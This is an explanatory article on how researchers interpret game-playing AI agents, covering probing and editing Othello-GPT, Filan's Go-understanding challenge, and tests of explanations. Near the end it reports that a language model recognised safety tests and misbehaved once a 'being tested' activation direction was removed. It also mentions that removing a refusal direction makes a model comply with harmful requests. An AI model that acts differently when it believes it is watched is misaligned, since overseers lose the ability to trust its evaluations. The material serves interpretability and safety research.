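# Explaining what game-playing AI agents have learned, and how to tell whether an explanation is right

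## Game-playing agents and the tools used to look inside them

A game-playing agent is a computer program that observes the state of a game and chooses actions in it. Agents now play chess, Go, StarCraft and other strategy games at or above the level of expert humans. Older chess programs chose moves using scoring formulas that programmers wrote by hand, so someone reading the code could usually work out why the program chose a move. Modern agents owe most of their strength to neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large number of weights that training gradually adjusts. Programmers don't choose these weights by hand, and the network's output is a move with no explanation.

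Interpretability research tries to explain what game-playing agents have learned. Some researchers experiment only on how an agent plays and don't look inside the program. Others study the numbers inside the network while it runs, or build explanations in words and pictures for human players. Following this work requires knowing the parts of an agent and a few research tools.

### The parts of an agent

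The network receives the state of the game as a list of numbers, such as a code for the piece on each square of a chessboard. The list passes through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers, called activations, from the numbers it receives. The activations change from one position to the next, while the network's weights stay the same.

Many such networks have two outputs, a policy and a value estimate. The policy is the rule that maps a state to an action or to probabilities over actions, such as 60 per cent for one move, 30 per cent for another and the remainder spread over the other moves. The value estimate is the agent's forecast of how the game will end from that state, often a number between −1 for a certain loss and 1 for a certain win. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues) examines the network of the chess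 engine Leela Chess Zero, which has both outputs. The network is a transformer, the type used in today's language models, and it handles each square of the board much as a language model handles a word.

Training sets the network's weights. A network can learn by imitating the moves in records of human games, or it can learn by reinforcement. In reinforcement learning, the agent plays and receives a numerical reward for winning or reaching some goal, and the training procedure shifts the weights to make rewarded actions more likely. In self-play, the agent plays against itself or a recent copy of itself, so its opponent improves as it does and training needs no human games.

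Many agents add search, the explicit exploration of possible future moves by a program outside the network. The usual form in board games is Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of continuations one simulated line at a time. At each position in the tree, a common version follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average value estimate of the positions reached through that move so far, P is the probability that the policy gives the move, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of times the search has tried the move, and c is a constant. A move that the policy favours gets an early bonus, and the bonus shrinks as the search tries the move again. If the resulting positions look bad, Q falls and the search turns elsewhere. After hundreds or thousands of simulated lines, the agent plays the move with the most visits.

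In agents such as DeepMind's AlphaZero, search also feeds back into training. Training pushes the policy towards the visit counts from the search and the value estimate towards the final result of the game. The network thus learns to reach in one pass some of the conclusions that took the search many passes.

This arrangement makes "why did it play that?" an ambiguous question. Suppose a chess agent gives up a knight. Perhaps the policy already gave the sacrifice a high probability, in which case the explanation lies in the features of the position that the network responds to. Perhaps the policy gave it only 2 per cent, and the search selected it because many of the lines that followed had high value estimates. Or the question may be about why the network developed such preferences, and the answer then lies in the games and rewards of its training. A researcher can switch the search off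 and let the policy move alone, but this only partly separates the network from the search, since the search relies on the network's value estimates and the network has learned from the results of earlier searches.

### Why researchers use games

Games avoid several difficulties of studying other AI systems. The rules are known exactly, so a short program can compute the correct answer to many questions about a position, and a researcher can check the network against it. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) gives this as a reason for studying a board game, because the state of the board is hard to read off a list of moves but easy to compute. Researchers can also construct any position, including ones that no real game would reach, and change a single piece while keeping everything else fixed. A computer can generate millions of games and run the same network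 on the same position as many times as needed.

A program can verify that a move was legal, and a strong engine can estimate whether it was good, but neither provides a correct explanation of why another agent chose it. *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2025) gives this lack of ground-truth explanations as a reason to develop reliable evaluation methods. Researchers therefore have to test an explanation of a game agent beyond checking that it agrees with the rules.

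### Tools for looking inside

A probe is a small model trained to read a chosen fact from a network's activations. The researcher runs the network on many positions, records the activations at one layer, and labels each record with the fact, such as whether a given square holds a black disc. The probe is then trained on some of the records and tested on the others. A linear probe can only take weighted sums of the activations, whereas a nonlinear probe has a hidden layer and can do some computing itself. *Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents*, an overview of the field, explains that simple probes are preferred because, if a probe has little capacity, its success must come from what the activations already represent. A good score shows that the information is there in an accessible form, but not whether the network uses it.

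The score itself also needs a yardstick. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes two. The floor is the score that a predictor reaches from some simple description of the input, without the network. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. What matters is the share of the gap that the probe closes:

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

If a probe is 80 per cent accurate and a simple count of the input is equally accurate, the share is zero.

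To find out what the network uses, researchers intervene by deliberately changing the agent's input, activations or weights and observing how its play changes. Ablation removes one component's contribution, for example by setting its activations to zero or to their average. If play changes, the behaviour depended on the component in some way, but this does not show what the component computes. Setting activations to zero may also put the network in a state that never occurs in normal play. Activation patching replaces activations from one run with those from another, such as a run on the same position with one pawn moved. It can locate the activations that carry the difference between the two inputs. The finding holds for the pairs of inputs the experimenter chose, and other pairs may involve other parts of the network.

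Steering adds a chosen direction to a network's activations to push its behaviour one way. Poupart and colleagues mention its use to make an agent favour different goals. Successful steering shows that a direction can control behaviour. But a hard enough push may produce behaviour through a mechanism the network never uses on its own, so steering is better evidence when the push is small and its effects are specific.

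All these methods require the researcher to guess in advance which fact or component matters. A sparse autoencoder reduces the need to guess. It is a model trained to represent a network's activations using a few features from a large set. People can label many of these features by looking at the inputs that activate them, and some may be concepts that nobody thought to look for. However, the features may not be the ones the network uses, and the autoencoder may miss some that are. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) tested eight designs on a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Only some of them helped separate legal from illegal moves better than the raw activations did. The paper also cites a 2024 report by Robert Huben and colleagues, whose sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board features.

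### Othello-GPT: reading the board, then changing it

That Othello network, Othello-GPT, is a convenient first example because it has few parts, with no value estimate and no search. Li and colleagues trained it only to continue a list of moves legally, not to win, so it is more a predictor of moves than a player.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own discs, and the trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. A square can change colour many times in a game. The list of moves records only where each disc was placed, not the flips, so working out the current board from it takes nontrivial computation.

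Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers. It receives a game as a sequence of moves, each represented by a symbol for one of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. Its training data contained no rules, colours or picture of a grid. Li and colleagues trained one version on about 140,000 games from championship play and another on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves. The synthetic version's first choice was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time and the championship version's 5.17 per cent, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. To check that the network had not memorised games, Li and colleagues removed every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data. The network trained on the remaining games still had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent.

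They then tested whether the activations encoded the board, using probes that classified each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20 per cent. Nonlinear probes reached an error rate of 1.7 per cent on the synthetic version, compared with about 26 per cent on an untrained network.

This result alone does not show that the network computes the board or uses it to predict moves. The list of moves completely determines the board, so a powerful enough probe could work out the board from a network that only carried the list forward. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the nonlinear probes, rather than the network, computed the board. Even if the network did compute it, the activations might encode the board as a by-product that has no influence on the predicted move.

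The second experiment tested whether the activations that the probe read influenced the network's predictions. Li and colleagues took a partly played game and picked one square, for example one with a white disc. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe read the disc as black, and repeated the adjustment at each later layer, because those layers would otherwise restore the original disc from unedited activations. They left the input moves unchanged. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors each illegal move it included and each legal move it missed. Over 1,000 cases, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the unedited network scored against the same altered boards.

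Another 1,000 cases used boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce. In these cases, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.59 to 0.06. This is the more informative of the two results because no game leads to these boards, so the edit cannot have worked by switching the network from one remembered game to another.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found out why the linear probes had failed. The network encodes each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, so a black disc switches category every turn. A linear probe reached 99.6 per cent accuracy with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", compared with 75 per cent with the colour labels. Because a linear probe can do so little computation of its own, this largely rules out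 the possibility that the probe had built the board itself. The edit also became simpler. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations, which is a form of steering, gave 0.10 errors on average, and adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc gave 0.02, compared with 2.73 with no edit.

Garg later compared these scores with a baseline predictor that tracks who placed each disc but ignores flips. This baseline classifies 80 per cent of squares correctly by colour. The old linear probe for colour scored only 74 per cent in his test, so its score is no evidence that the network keeps track of flips. The "mine" and "yours" probe scored 99 per cent, which closes 92 per cent of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling.

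A linear probe can find information in a layer even when the network makes no further use of it. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained Othello networks of several sizes and edited the board representation at one layer at a time. In the eight-layer network, the edits worked best in the middle layers. In the last two layers they had no effect on the predicted move, although linear probes read the board there with 99.5 per cent accuracy, presumably because earlier layers had already used it. A single-layer network was a clearer example. It predicted legal moves about 95 per cent of the time, and a linear probe could read much of the board from it. Yet editing that board did not change its predictions as it should have if the network relied on it, so the probe results alone would have been misleading.

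The larger network's internal representation of the board does not explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which the whole board was correct with the earliest at which the predicted moves were. From about the thirtieth move onwards, the moves sometimes came first, and this happened more often as the game went on. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier research more simply, saying that the network first works out the board and then derives the legal moves. Late in a game, few squares are empty and most of them are legal, so a cruder rule may be enough. Edits to the board representation still worked in late positions, with 0.112 errors on average, so Nanda and colleagues suggested that several mechanisms operate side by side.

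### Is it a model of the game?

Many researchers call the board representation inside Othello-GPT a "world model", meaning an internal stand-in for the process that generates the data. The edits show that the network represents the board and that its predictions depend on this representation. Researchers disagree about whether that amounts to a model of Othello, and about which test should decide the question.

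Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, argue that language models trained on Othello games learn to represent the board. They trained seven models, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2. With the full synthetic data, each model chose an illegal next move less than 0.1 per cent of the time. To avoid the weaknesses of probes, Yuan and Søgaard learned a mapping from one model's activations to another's and measured how closely the two then matched. The similarity scores ranged from 69 to 97 per cent, which they took as strong evidence that different models learn the same features of the board.

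This inference has a gap, because two networks that process the same lists of moves may agree for many reasons other than a shared map of the board. The models in that comparison had trained on only 20,000 games, and those trained on synthetic games still chose an illegal move between 27 and 38 per cent of the time. Their activations resembled one another well before their play obeyed the rules. On the paper's harder task, which required the models to produce two moves in a row, error rates rose to between 3 and 6 per cent with the full synthetic data and to more than 20 per cent with the full championship data.

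Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, doubt that legal next moves are the right thing to count. In their example, a simplified Connect-4, players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, more than 99 per cent of positions have no full column, and in all of those a program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move.

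Their alternative rests on an old theorem about formal languages. Two sequences of moves that lead to the same position have exactly the same legal continuations, while for two that lead to different positions, some continuation is legal after only one of them, though it may be many moves long. They sampled pairs of Othello openings that arrive at the same board and measured how often the network accepted the same continuations after each, a score they call compression. For pairs that arrive at different boards, they measured precision, the share of the network's distinctions that are correct, and recall, the share of the true distinctions that it makes. They also occasionally replaced the network's chosen move with another legal one and checked whether the rest of the game stayed legal. They ran these tests on the two versions of Othello-GPT that Li and colleagues had trained.

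| Test by Vafa and colleagues (1.00 is perfect) | Championship version | Synthetic version |
|---|---|---|
| Compression: same board, same continuations | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Distinction between boards, precision | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Distinction between boards, recall | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Legal games, no moves replaced | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Legal games, 1% of moves replaced at random | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Legal games, 10% of moves replaced at random | 0.05 | 0.97 |

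The answer therefore depends on the training data. The network trained on random legal games almost always treats equivalent histories alike, but the network trained on expert games fails to do so. Its play deteriorates badly once a game departs from the lines experts play, although the games it generates on its own are entirely legal.

The score of 0.00 probably overstates the failure somewhat. The compression test counts a move as accepted if the network gives it a probability above 1 per cent, and a pair of openings fails if a single sampled continuation is accepted after one and rejected after the other. A network that imitates experts gives many legal but weak moves a probability close to that threshold, so a small change in probability can make a pair fail. The test with replaced moves does not have this problem, and it also counts against the championship version. So do the original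 probes, the best of which, a nonlinear one, had an error rate of 9.4 per cent on the championship version, more than five times the rate on the synthetic one. Separating the two versions removes much of the apparent conflict between the two camps, because Nanda and colleagues obtained their results on the synthetic version, which passes the tests of Vafa and colleagues.

Even a network that passes may have learned something narrower than the board. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) retrained sequence models on small sets of new examples and studied how they generalised. A model that organises its input by board position should give the same answer for the same position. Their Othello models instead tended to treat different boards as alike if they had the same legal next moves, which is a natural shortcut for a network trained only to predict legal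 moves. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves also rises as the game proceeds, reaching 7.1 per cent at move 58. A test that checks only the model's top choice would mostly miss this.

According to Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, the edits justify saying that the network acquired a representation of the board and uses it to predict moves, even on boards that no legal game reaches. They do not show whether the trained network could infer the rules of a different game from examples, which the phrase "world model" may suggest. A network could have the first ability without the second, as a person can read maps well but be unable to draw one of a new city.

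## What it would take to have explained an agent

The edits to Othello-GPT support one claim, that this small network represents the board and uses that representation to predict moves. Explaining a strong player would take many such claims, and researchers have not agreed on how many would be enough. In *Challenge* (2021), the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan set nearly the highest possible standard by challenging readers to know everything that the best Go program knows about Go.

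### The Go challenge

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. The strongest publicly available program in 2021 was David Wu's KataGo, which learns through self-play and combines a network with Monte Carlo tree search.

Under Filan's conditions, a person has to know literally everything that a Go program knows. The program has to be the best one the person has access to, or a version so close in strength that match results can hardly separate them. Anyone who finds existing programs too hard to understand may build a clearer one, as long as it is also the best. The best program from a year earlier does not count, though Filan offered a "silver medal" for understanding any program that was the best at some point after the post appeared. Filan set the time limit because understanding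 has to keep up with the pace of AI development. Go also suited the purpose because its best programs plan ahead, so explaining them takes more than listing the shapes that a network detects.

Someone who has explained a game-playing program should be able to predict how it would respond to a new strategy without running it, and to write a new program that plays just like it without copying the numbers in its network. Filan's example of a new strategy was mimic Go, in which a player copies each of the opponent's moves on the opposite side of the board. Knowing the program's habits could be enough to predict its response to mimic Go but not to write a replica, and a replica that matches the program in ordinary games might respond differently to mimic Go.

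Filan thought that success would take a massive effort and had no private reason to think it was more likely than it appeared. Part of the challenge was defining success satisfactorily, and most of the discussion under the post was about how to do that.

### What a program knows

Many readers objected that nobody had said what it means for a Go program to know something. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, warned in the discussion under Filan's post that some versions of the goal are unmanageable, like turning an athlete's ingrained instincts into a list of statements. Ngo defined knowing a fact as having a mental model that matches reality fairly well and from which the fact is fairly easy to extract. By that definition, a trained network knows a lot about Go, roughly as a dog knows a lot about running, but the procedure that trained it need not know anything. Filan was less sure about the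 procedure, because it simulates games and determines the winner, which makes the rules easy to extract from it.

A statement of what an agent knows also has to specify how much computation it includes. A commenter called ESRogs imagined that the best Go program might be an instruction to train a network for a million years and then play. Such a program knows almost nothing when it starts, but Filan would credit it with whatever the trained network ends up knowing. KataGo raises the same problem on a smaller scale, because its network may misjudge a position that its search then judges correctly.

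*AlphaGo knows how to play Go extremely well now, or does it?* (2017), a university blog post by Responsible Intelligent Systems, made the stronger complaint that the knowledge in DeepMind's Go program was entirely implicit and that people could extract it only by playing against the program. The second claim no longer holds, because probes can extract some of what game networks represent, and researchers have found chess concepts inside AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

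Another objection is that what the program knows may be impossible to state briefly. One commenter suggested that much of a Go program's knowledge could be a weighted sum of 20,000 board features that predicts who will win. The weights might follow no pattern and simply be the numbers that predict best. One could reply by accepting "the network adds up a great many features here" as understanding, which makes the challenge easier but gives up on knowing everything.

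Some evidence suggests that the worry is realistic. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) breaks a Go network's value estimate into contributions from combinations of stones. Many of these combinations contain many stones, which suggests that the network memorised them for particular positions. But different combinations often share a smaller group, as {1, 3, 4, 5, 8}, {1, 3, 8} and {1, 3, 8, 9} share stones 1, 3 and 8. Working with professional players, the researchers found that many of the shared groups' effects fitted human ideas about good shape and a few conflicted with them. So part of the apparent memorising has a structure that people can learn, although this does not show how much of the network's play the shared groups account for.

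*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) argues that networks that play Go well reflect the complexity of the game. It also reports that image-recognition networks trained on a standard set of photographs cannot readily be shrunk below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. That figure limits how small a working copy can be, but it doesn't determine how much a person would need to learn to predict most of what the network does.

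Donald Hobson, another commenter, pointed out that some of those numbers come from chance. Training starts from random weights, and a second network trained the same way from different ones would play about as well but choose a different move in many positions. Nobody can derive such choices from the principles of Go, so one can only copy them. Filan answered that an inexact description of how the program responds to given strategies would be enough if it captured the relevant details.

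Which details an explanation needs depends on its purpose. Go players value a shape called a ponnuki, four stones around a point where they have captured an enemy stone, and they know that other stones nearby can reduce its worth. KataGo may calculate exactly how much. One commenter suggested treating such details as mere implementation if they differ between equally strong programs. This works if the aim is to learn about Go, but an explanation of KataGo in particular must also include those details.

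A chess endgame table lists the result of perfect play for every position with a small number of pieces. A program builds it by working backwards from the final positions. The entries are all correct, but they come without reasons. The way the table is built is easy to understand, but knowing it does not enable anyone to play these endgames perfectly.

Some philosophers link understanding to compression. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes Daniel Wilkenfeld's account, in which people understand a subject better if they can generate more information about it from less memorised information. Someone who memorised the table would do badly by this standard, because they would have stored every answer. A person who knew the short program that builds the table by heart would do extremely well, but still couldn't say why White wins a particular position.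 To understand the game, a person must also be able to get answers from what they have memorised with a reasonable amount of work.

Finally, one person may be unable to hold the whole explanation in mind, but could look up the relevant part of the network for each question. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* later argued that this does not solve the problem, because a perfect answer also requires ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that would change it. This is a strong argument against certainty, but a weaker one against answers that are right nearly all the time, which is all that people expect from an account of a human player.

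### Answering questions, and answering them for someone

The commenter Nisan preferred a weaker goal: a system that correctly explains any game, move, position or principle as the program understands it, without any person having to know everything at once. An endgame table already meets part of this standard, since it shows whether a position is a win for White. The user still has to know what to ask, and Filan suggested that a Go professional might come close to knowing it all in this way. A complete transcript of the program's knowledge would be unusable, but a professional would know where to look in it.

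Language models have made such systems easier to build. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe another's activations in words and a third to reconstruct the activations from the description. If the reconstruction is good, the description must carry information about the activations. The training does not directly reward descriptions for stating what actually produced the behaviour, so the researchers checked their findings by independent methods. A system that answers questions about a Go program would need the same checks, because its answers could be fluent but wrong.

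A good answer may also depend on who it is for. Another commenter on Filan's post proposed treating an explanation's quality as a function of the agent, the explanation and the learner. One can then look for the explanation that works best on average over many learners, or best for a particular learner. The commenter thought the challenge was nearly impossible with a single explanation for everyone, since efficient teaching builds on what the learner already knows. Nisan asked whether the program's knowledge would fit into a one-year course for Go professionals. Such a course could leave out whatever is not knowledge and explain much of the rest in terms that professionals already use.

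### Predicting the agent's moves

If "know" is too vague, one can replace it with checkable abilities. One commenter suggested measuring how accurately a person predicts the Go program's moves. In a prediction test, a person uses the explanation to predict what the agent will do in situations that weren't used to build the explanation. Researchers in explainable AI call this ability to simulate the agent simulatability. Passing the test shows that the explanation holds beyond the examples that suggested it.

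The commenter proposed the Brier score as the measure. The forecaster gives each possible move a probability, p. The outcome, o, is 1 for the move that the agent plays and 0 for every other move. The score is the sum over all moves of

(p − o)²

Suppose the forecast gives three moves probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the agent plays the first. The score is 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14. If the agent had played the third, the score would have been 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.81 = 1.34. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 2. The commenter required a score of zero for success, which is unattainable if the agent chooses partly at random. Even a forecaster who knew the exact percentages would average 0.46 for an agent that plays those three moves 70, 20 and 10 per cent of the time.

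A forecaster can easily predict a program's moves without understanding it, by running a second copy or working through its code by hand. The commenter wanted to forbid both methods. But banning all computer help would make the task harder than being the best Go player in the world, because the forecaster would have to match the program's choices as well as its strength. Filan's compromise was to let forecasters use a program they had written themselves, as long as it was not just a copy.

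The commenter also mentioned a subtler trick, which is to choose positions where every Go program would make the same move and then consult a different program. An honest forecaster can benefit from this effect by accident, because many positions have one clearly best move and strong players often agree on it. Someone who knows a lot about Go could therefore predict the agent's move without knowing anything about the agent.

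Suppose that strong programs all choose the same move in 80 of 100 test positions. A forecaster who knows only what good play looks like predicts the agent's move correctly in those 80 and in perhaps 10 of the other 20, which is 90 per cent accuracy. A second forecaster, who has an explanation of this particular agent, gets the same 80 and 15 of the others, which is 95 per cent. The explanation raises overall accuracy by only 5 percentage points, but it raises accuracy from 50 to 75 per cent in the 20 positions where strong programs differ.

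A prediction score needs a baseline, as a probe's score does. A good baseline is how well the agent's moves are predicted by another agent of similar strength, or by a person who has seen the same games but not the explanation. The most informative positions are those where strong agents choose different moves and each has a clear preference. When several moves are about equally good, the agent's choice may be little more than chance.

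### Changing, rebuilding and teaching

A person can predict an agent's behavior correctly for the wrong reason. Someone might notice that a Go program avoids one corner whenever it is far ahead and conclude that the lead is the cause, when the program is actually responding to a group of stones that usually appears in such games. To tell which explanation is right, a researcher can run an intervention test, which means changing the factor given in the explanation and checking whether play changes as predicted. If the network avoids the corner because it represents a group there as dead, then editing that representation from dead to alive should make it play there. A change of the same size to unrelated activations should not have this effect. This comparison helps rule out the possibility that the edit changed the move only by damaging the network.

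In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as seeking causal and falsifiable explanations, which makes this kind of testing part of the field's definition. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) gives an example from language models. If one direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply with them.

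Passing an intervention test shows that the named component influences the behaviour but, as with ablation, doesn't show how the mechanism works. A correct explanation can also fail the test. Google DeepMind's researchers point to self-repair, in which other parts of a network make up for the part that an experimenter has removed, so play hardly changes even though the removed part produced the behaviour before.

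Stricter versions replace more of the network. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, favours two in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. In the first, the researcher uses the written explanation of a feature to calculate when the feature should be active, replaces the real values with the calculated ones, and checks that the network's performance does not drop. The second, causal scrubbing, swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies this should make no difference. Gao says every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests researchers can devise, so researchers have to use weaker ones.

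The reconstruction test goes further and corresponds to Filan's second requirement. A programmer writes a new program from the explanation and compares its play with the agent's. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, recommended a small-scale version in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, a 2021 response to a funder's call for research proposals. He based it on an experiment on an image-recognition network. Researchers set a group of neurons that seemed to detect curves to zero, and accuracy fell by 3.3 per cent. They then replaced the neurons with a hand-written curve detector, which recovered half of the loss.

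Christiano valued this kind of evidence above almost anything else known about neural networks, but he had reservations about the result. The sample was small. Setting neurons to zero may do so much damage that even a crude substitute would recover half of what was lost. Curves may also be among the easiest things in the network to explain. A replacement that worked at least as well as the original would be much more convincing.

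To pass, the new program must consist of parts that its author understands. Otherwise one could train a second network to imitate the first (distillation) and get a good replica with no explanation. RevengeBench, a later benchmark, sets the related task of rebuilding an unseen program from how it plays. A close match in ordinary games is weak evidence about rare positions, and for strong agents it must be compared with the same baseline as prediction. Hobson's point about chance applies here too, since a new program may capture everything there is to understand about an agent and still choose differently in positions where the original's choice depends on its random starting weights.

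People who want to play better will naturally judge an explanation by whether it teaches them anything. In a teaching test, a person or another agent learns the explanation, and researchers measure whether the learner gets better at playing or at predicting the agent being explained. Nisan's one-year course would be a test of this kind. Passing shows that the explanation contains something useful in a form the learner can absorb.

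If learners play better after studying an explanation, the improvement may come from practice alone, so the test needs a comparison group that studies the same positions without the explanation. Even then, an explanation can teach good Go without giving the reason the agent chose its moves. A commentator might justify a move with a sound principle that the network does not represent. Learners' improvement at predicting the agent's moves, especially where it plays differently from other strong players, is therefore stronger evidence that a lesson is about the agent than improvement in their own play. If learners do not improve, the explanation may still be correct but too complicated for them.

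### How much of the play is covered

An explanation can pass all these tests on a few kinds of move and leave the rest unexplained. Its coverage is the share of the agent's behaviour, including mistakes, that it accounts for. An account of only KataGo's good moves would have missed the weakness that other researchers later found, which did not show in its record of wins. How often a behaviour occurs can also be a poor guide to its importance, because the positions that expose a weakness may rarely occur in ordinary games.

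The more of an agent's behavior an explanation covers, the less accurate it tends to be. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Graphs and Intention*, measured this tradeoff in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks make and serve onion soup together. They observed each trained agent for 1,500 games and described every state by a few facts, such as what the cook was holding and whether the soup was ready. They counted what the agent did in each state and what happened next, then used these counts to estimate the probability that it would reach a given goal, such as serving soup. They called this probability the agent's intention.

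An explanation such as "it is going to serve soup" applies in a state only if the intention reaches a threshold that the user chooses. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues calculated how often the agent is in a state where some explanation applies, which measures coverage, and how often the agent then achieves the goal, which they call reliability.

An invented example shows the trade-off between how often an explanation applies and how reliable it is. Suppose an agent spends 50 per cent of its time in states where its intention to serve is 0.9, 30 per cent where it is 0.6, and 20 per cent where it is 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the explanation applies 80 per cent of the time, and its reliability is (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6) / 0.8, or about 79 per cent. A threshold of 0.8 raises reliability to 90 per cent, but the explanation then applies only half the time.

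One state from the experiment shows what a simple explanation can leave out. A cook stands at a pot of finished soup with a dish in hand. Its intention to serve is 0.505, just above the threshold of 0.5, so the method reports that it intends to serve. But the cook gives up almost half the time, often to let its partner serve instead. The partner is close to the dishes and may be picking one up, and it stops cooking if it gets stuck holding a dish with no soup to put in it. A fuller explanation would be longer because it would have to mention the partner.

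The measure of reliability records whether the goal comes about, not whether the agent pursues it, and the researchers acknowledge that attributing intentions to an opaque program can be dangerous. The method also cannot account for actions that the agent never took while under observation, so it would not help with a strategy as unusual as mimic Go.

Simplicity and accuracy conflict in any explanation meant for people. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues note that the most reliable explanation of a program would be a detailed breakdown of its code, while the easiest to follow might be a simplified and possibly misleading description. But some simplifications lose very little accuracy. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) cites research showing that any predictive model can be used to compress data, and any compressor to predict. If an agent's play has regularities, a short description can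 capture them and predict well. The conflict begins once the description has captured those regularities, and measuring accuracy as the explanation gets longer would show where that point is.

### Complete and practical understanding

Filan's challenge belongs to an ambitious tradition. testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that researchers at first compared their task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described the goal as a highly precise scan, like an MRI, that would fully reveal how a model works inside.

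Gao gives two reasons to keep aiming for full understanding. First, different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, and looking at the mechanism can settle in one step what would otherwise take many experiments. Gao compares this to using a debugger after a long time guessing from a program's printed output. Second, future AI systems will probably differ greatly from today's, and a method is more likely to keep working, or at least to show warning signs before it fails, if people know why it works.

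Researchers have made progress with language models. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen components, each with 64 channels. Gao's team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but in new models trained to be easier to interpret, so the comparison with an existing model is not exact. According to testingthewaters, the interpretability company Goodfire reported in late 2026 that most neurons in the language models it studied have one main role, and that removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations increased error by only 2.9 per cent. If game networks are similar, there may be less to explain than their size suggests.

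Google DeepMind's interpretability team nevertheless gave up complete reverse engineering as its main goal in 2025, disappointed by its own and others' progress. Its researchers now start with a practical problem and a task for measuring progress on it, then use the simplest method that works. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which they judged largely by how accurately the tools reproduced a network's activations. In hindsight, they thought this had taught them little about what the tools were good for.

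Their main example concerns Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had become good at recognising tests and misbehaved in none of a set of safety tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. Their understanding of the model was very incomplete, but it was enough for this purpose. The introduction to Robert Wiblin's 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, suggests a standard of detecting 90 per cent of the concepts a model is using, 90 per cent of the time, and using other methods to fill the gaps. Whether that is enough depends on which concepts are missed.

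Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly to explain the mechanisms of neural networks in full, and now favours research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people need ways to monitor what happens inside them.

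A critic in the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that planning research around near-term impact steers people away from important discoveries, because Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be useful for. Others replied that most progress comes from small practical steps. Neither side has specific enough evidence to settle how a research team should divide its time.

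Google DeepMind's researchers want a project that aims at understanding to make a prediction that could turn out false, and Gao also wants measurable standards. But they disagree about what counts as success. Google DeepMind's team would judge even reverse engineering by its results on practical tasks, while Gao would judge it by how strictly the explanation matches the network. These standards could easily lead to different verdicts on research on a Go program. A player who finds a winning trick by trial and error has a useful result but no explanation of why it works against the program, and a faithful account of how the network evaluates a corner might not help anyone win.

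## RevengeBench: recovering a program from how it plays

Nobody has a correct explanation of KataGo to check a reconstruction against. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using hidden players whose source code the researchers already have. A language model watches one of these players, tries to work out how it chooses its moves, and writes a program meant to make the same choices. This is the reconstruction test with a language model in place of the programmer. The model can also run experiments on the hidden player, so the results give some idea of how much experiments add to observation.

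### Hidden programs with known answers

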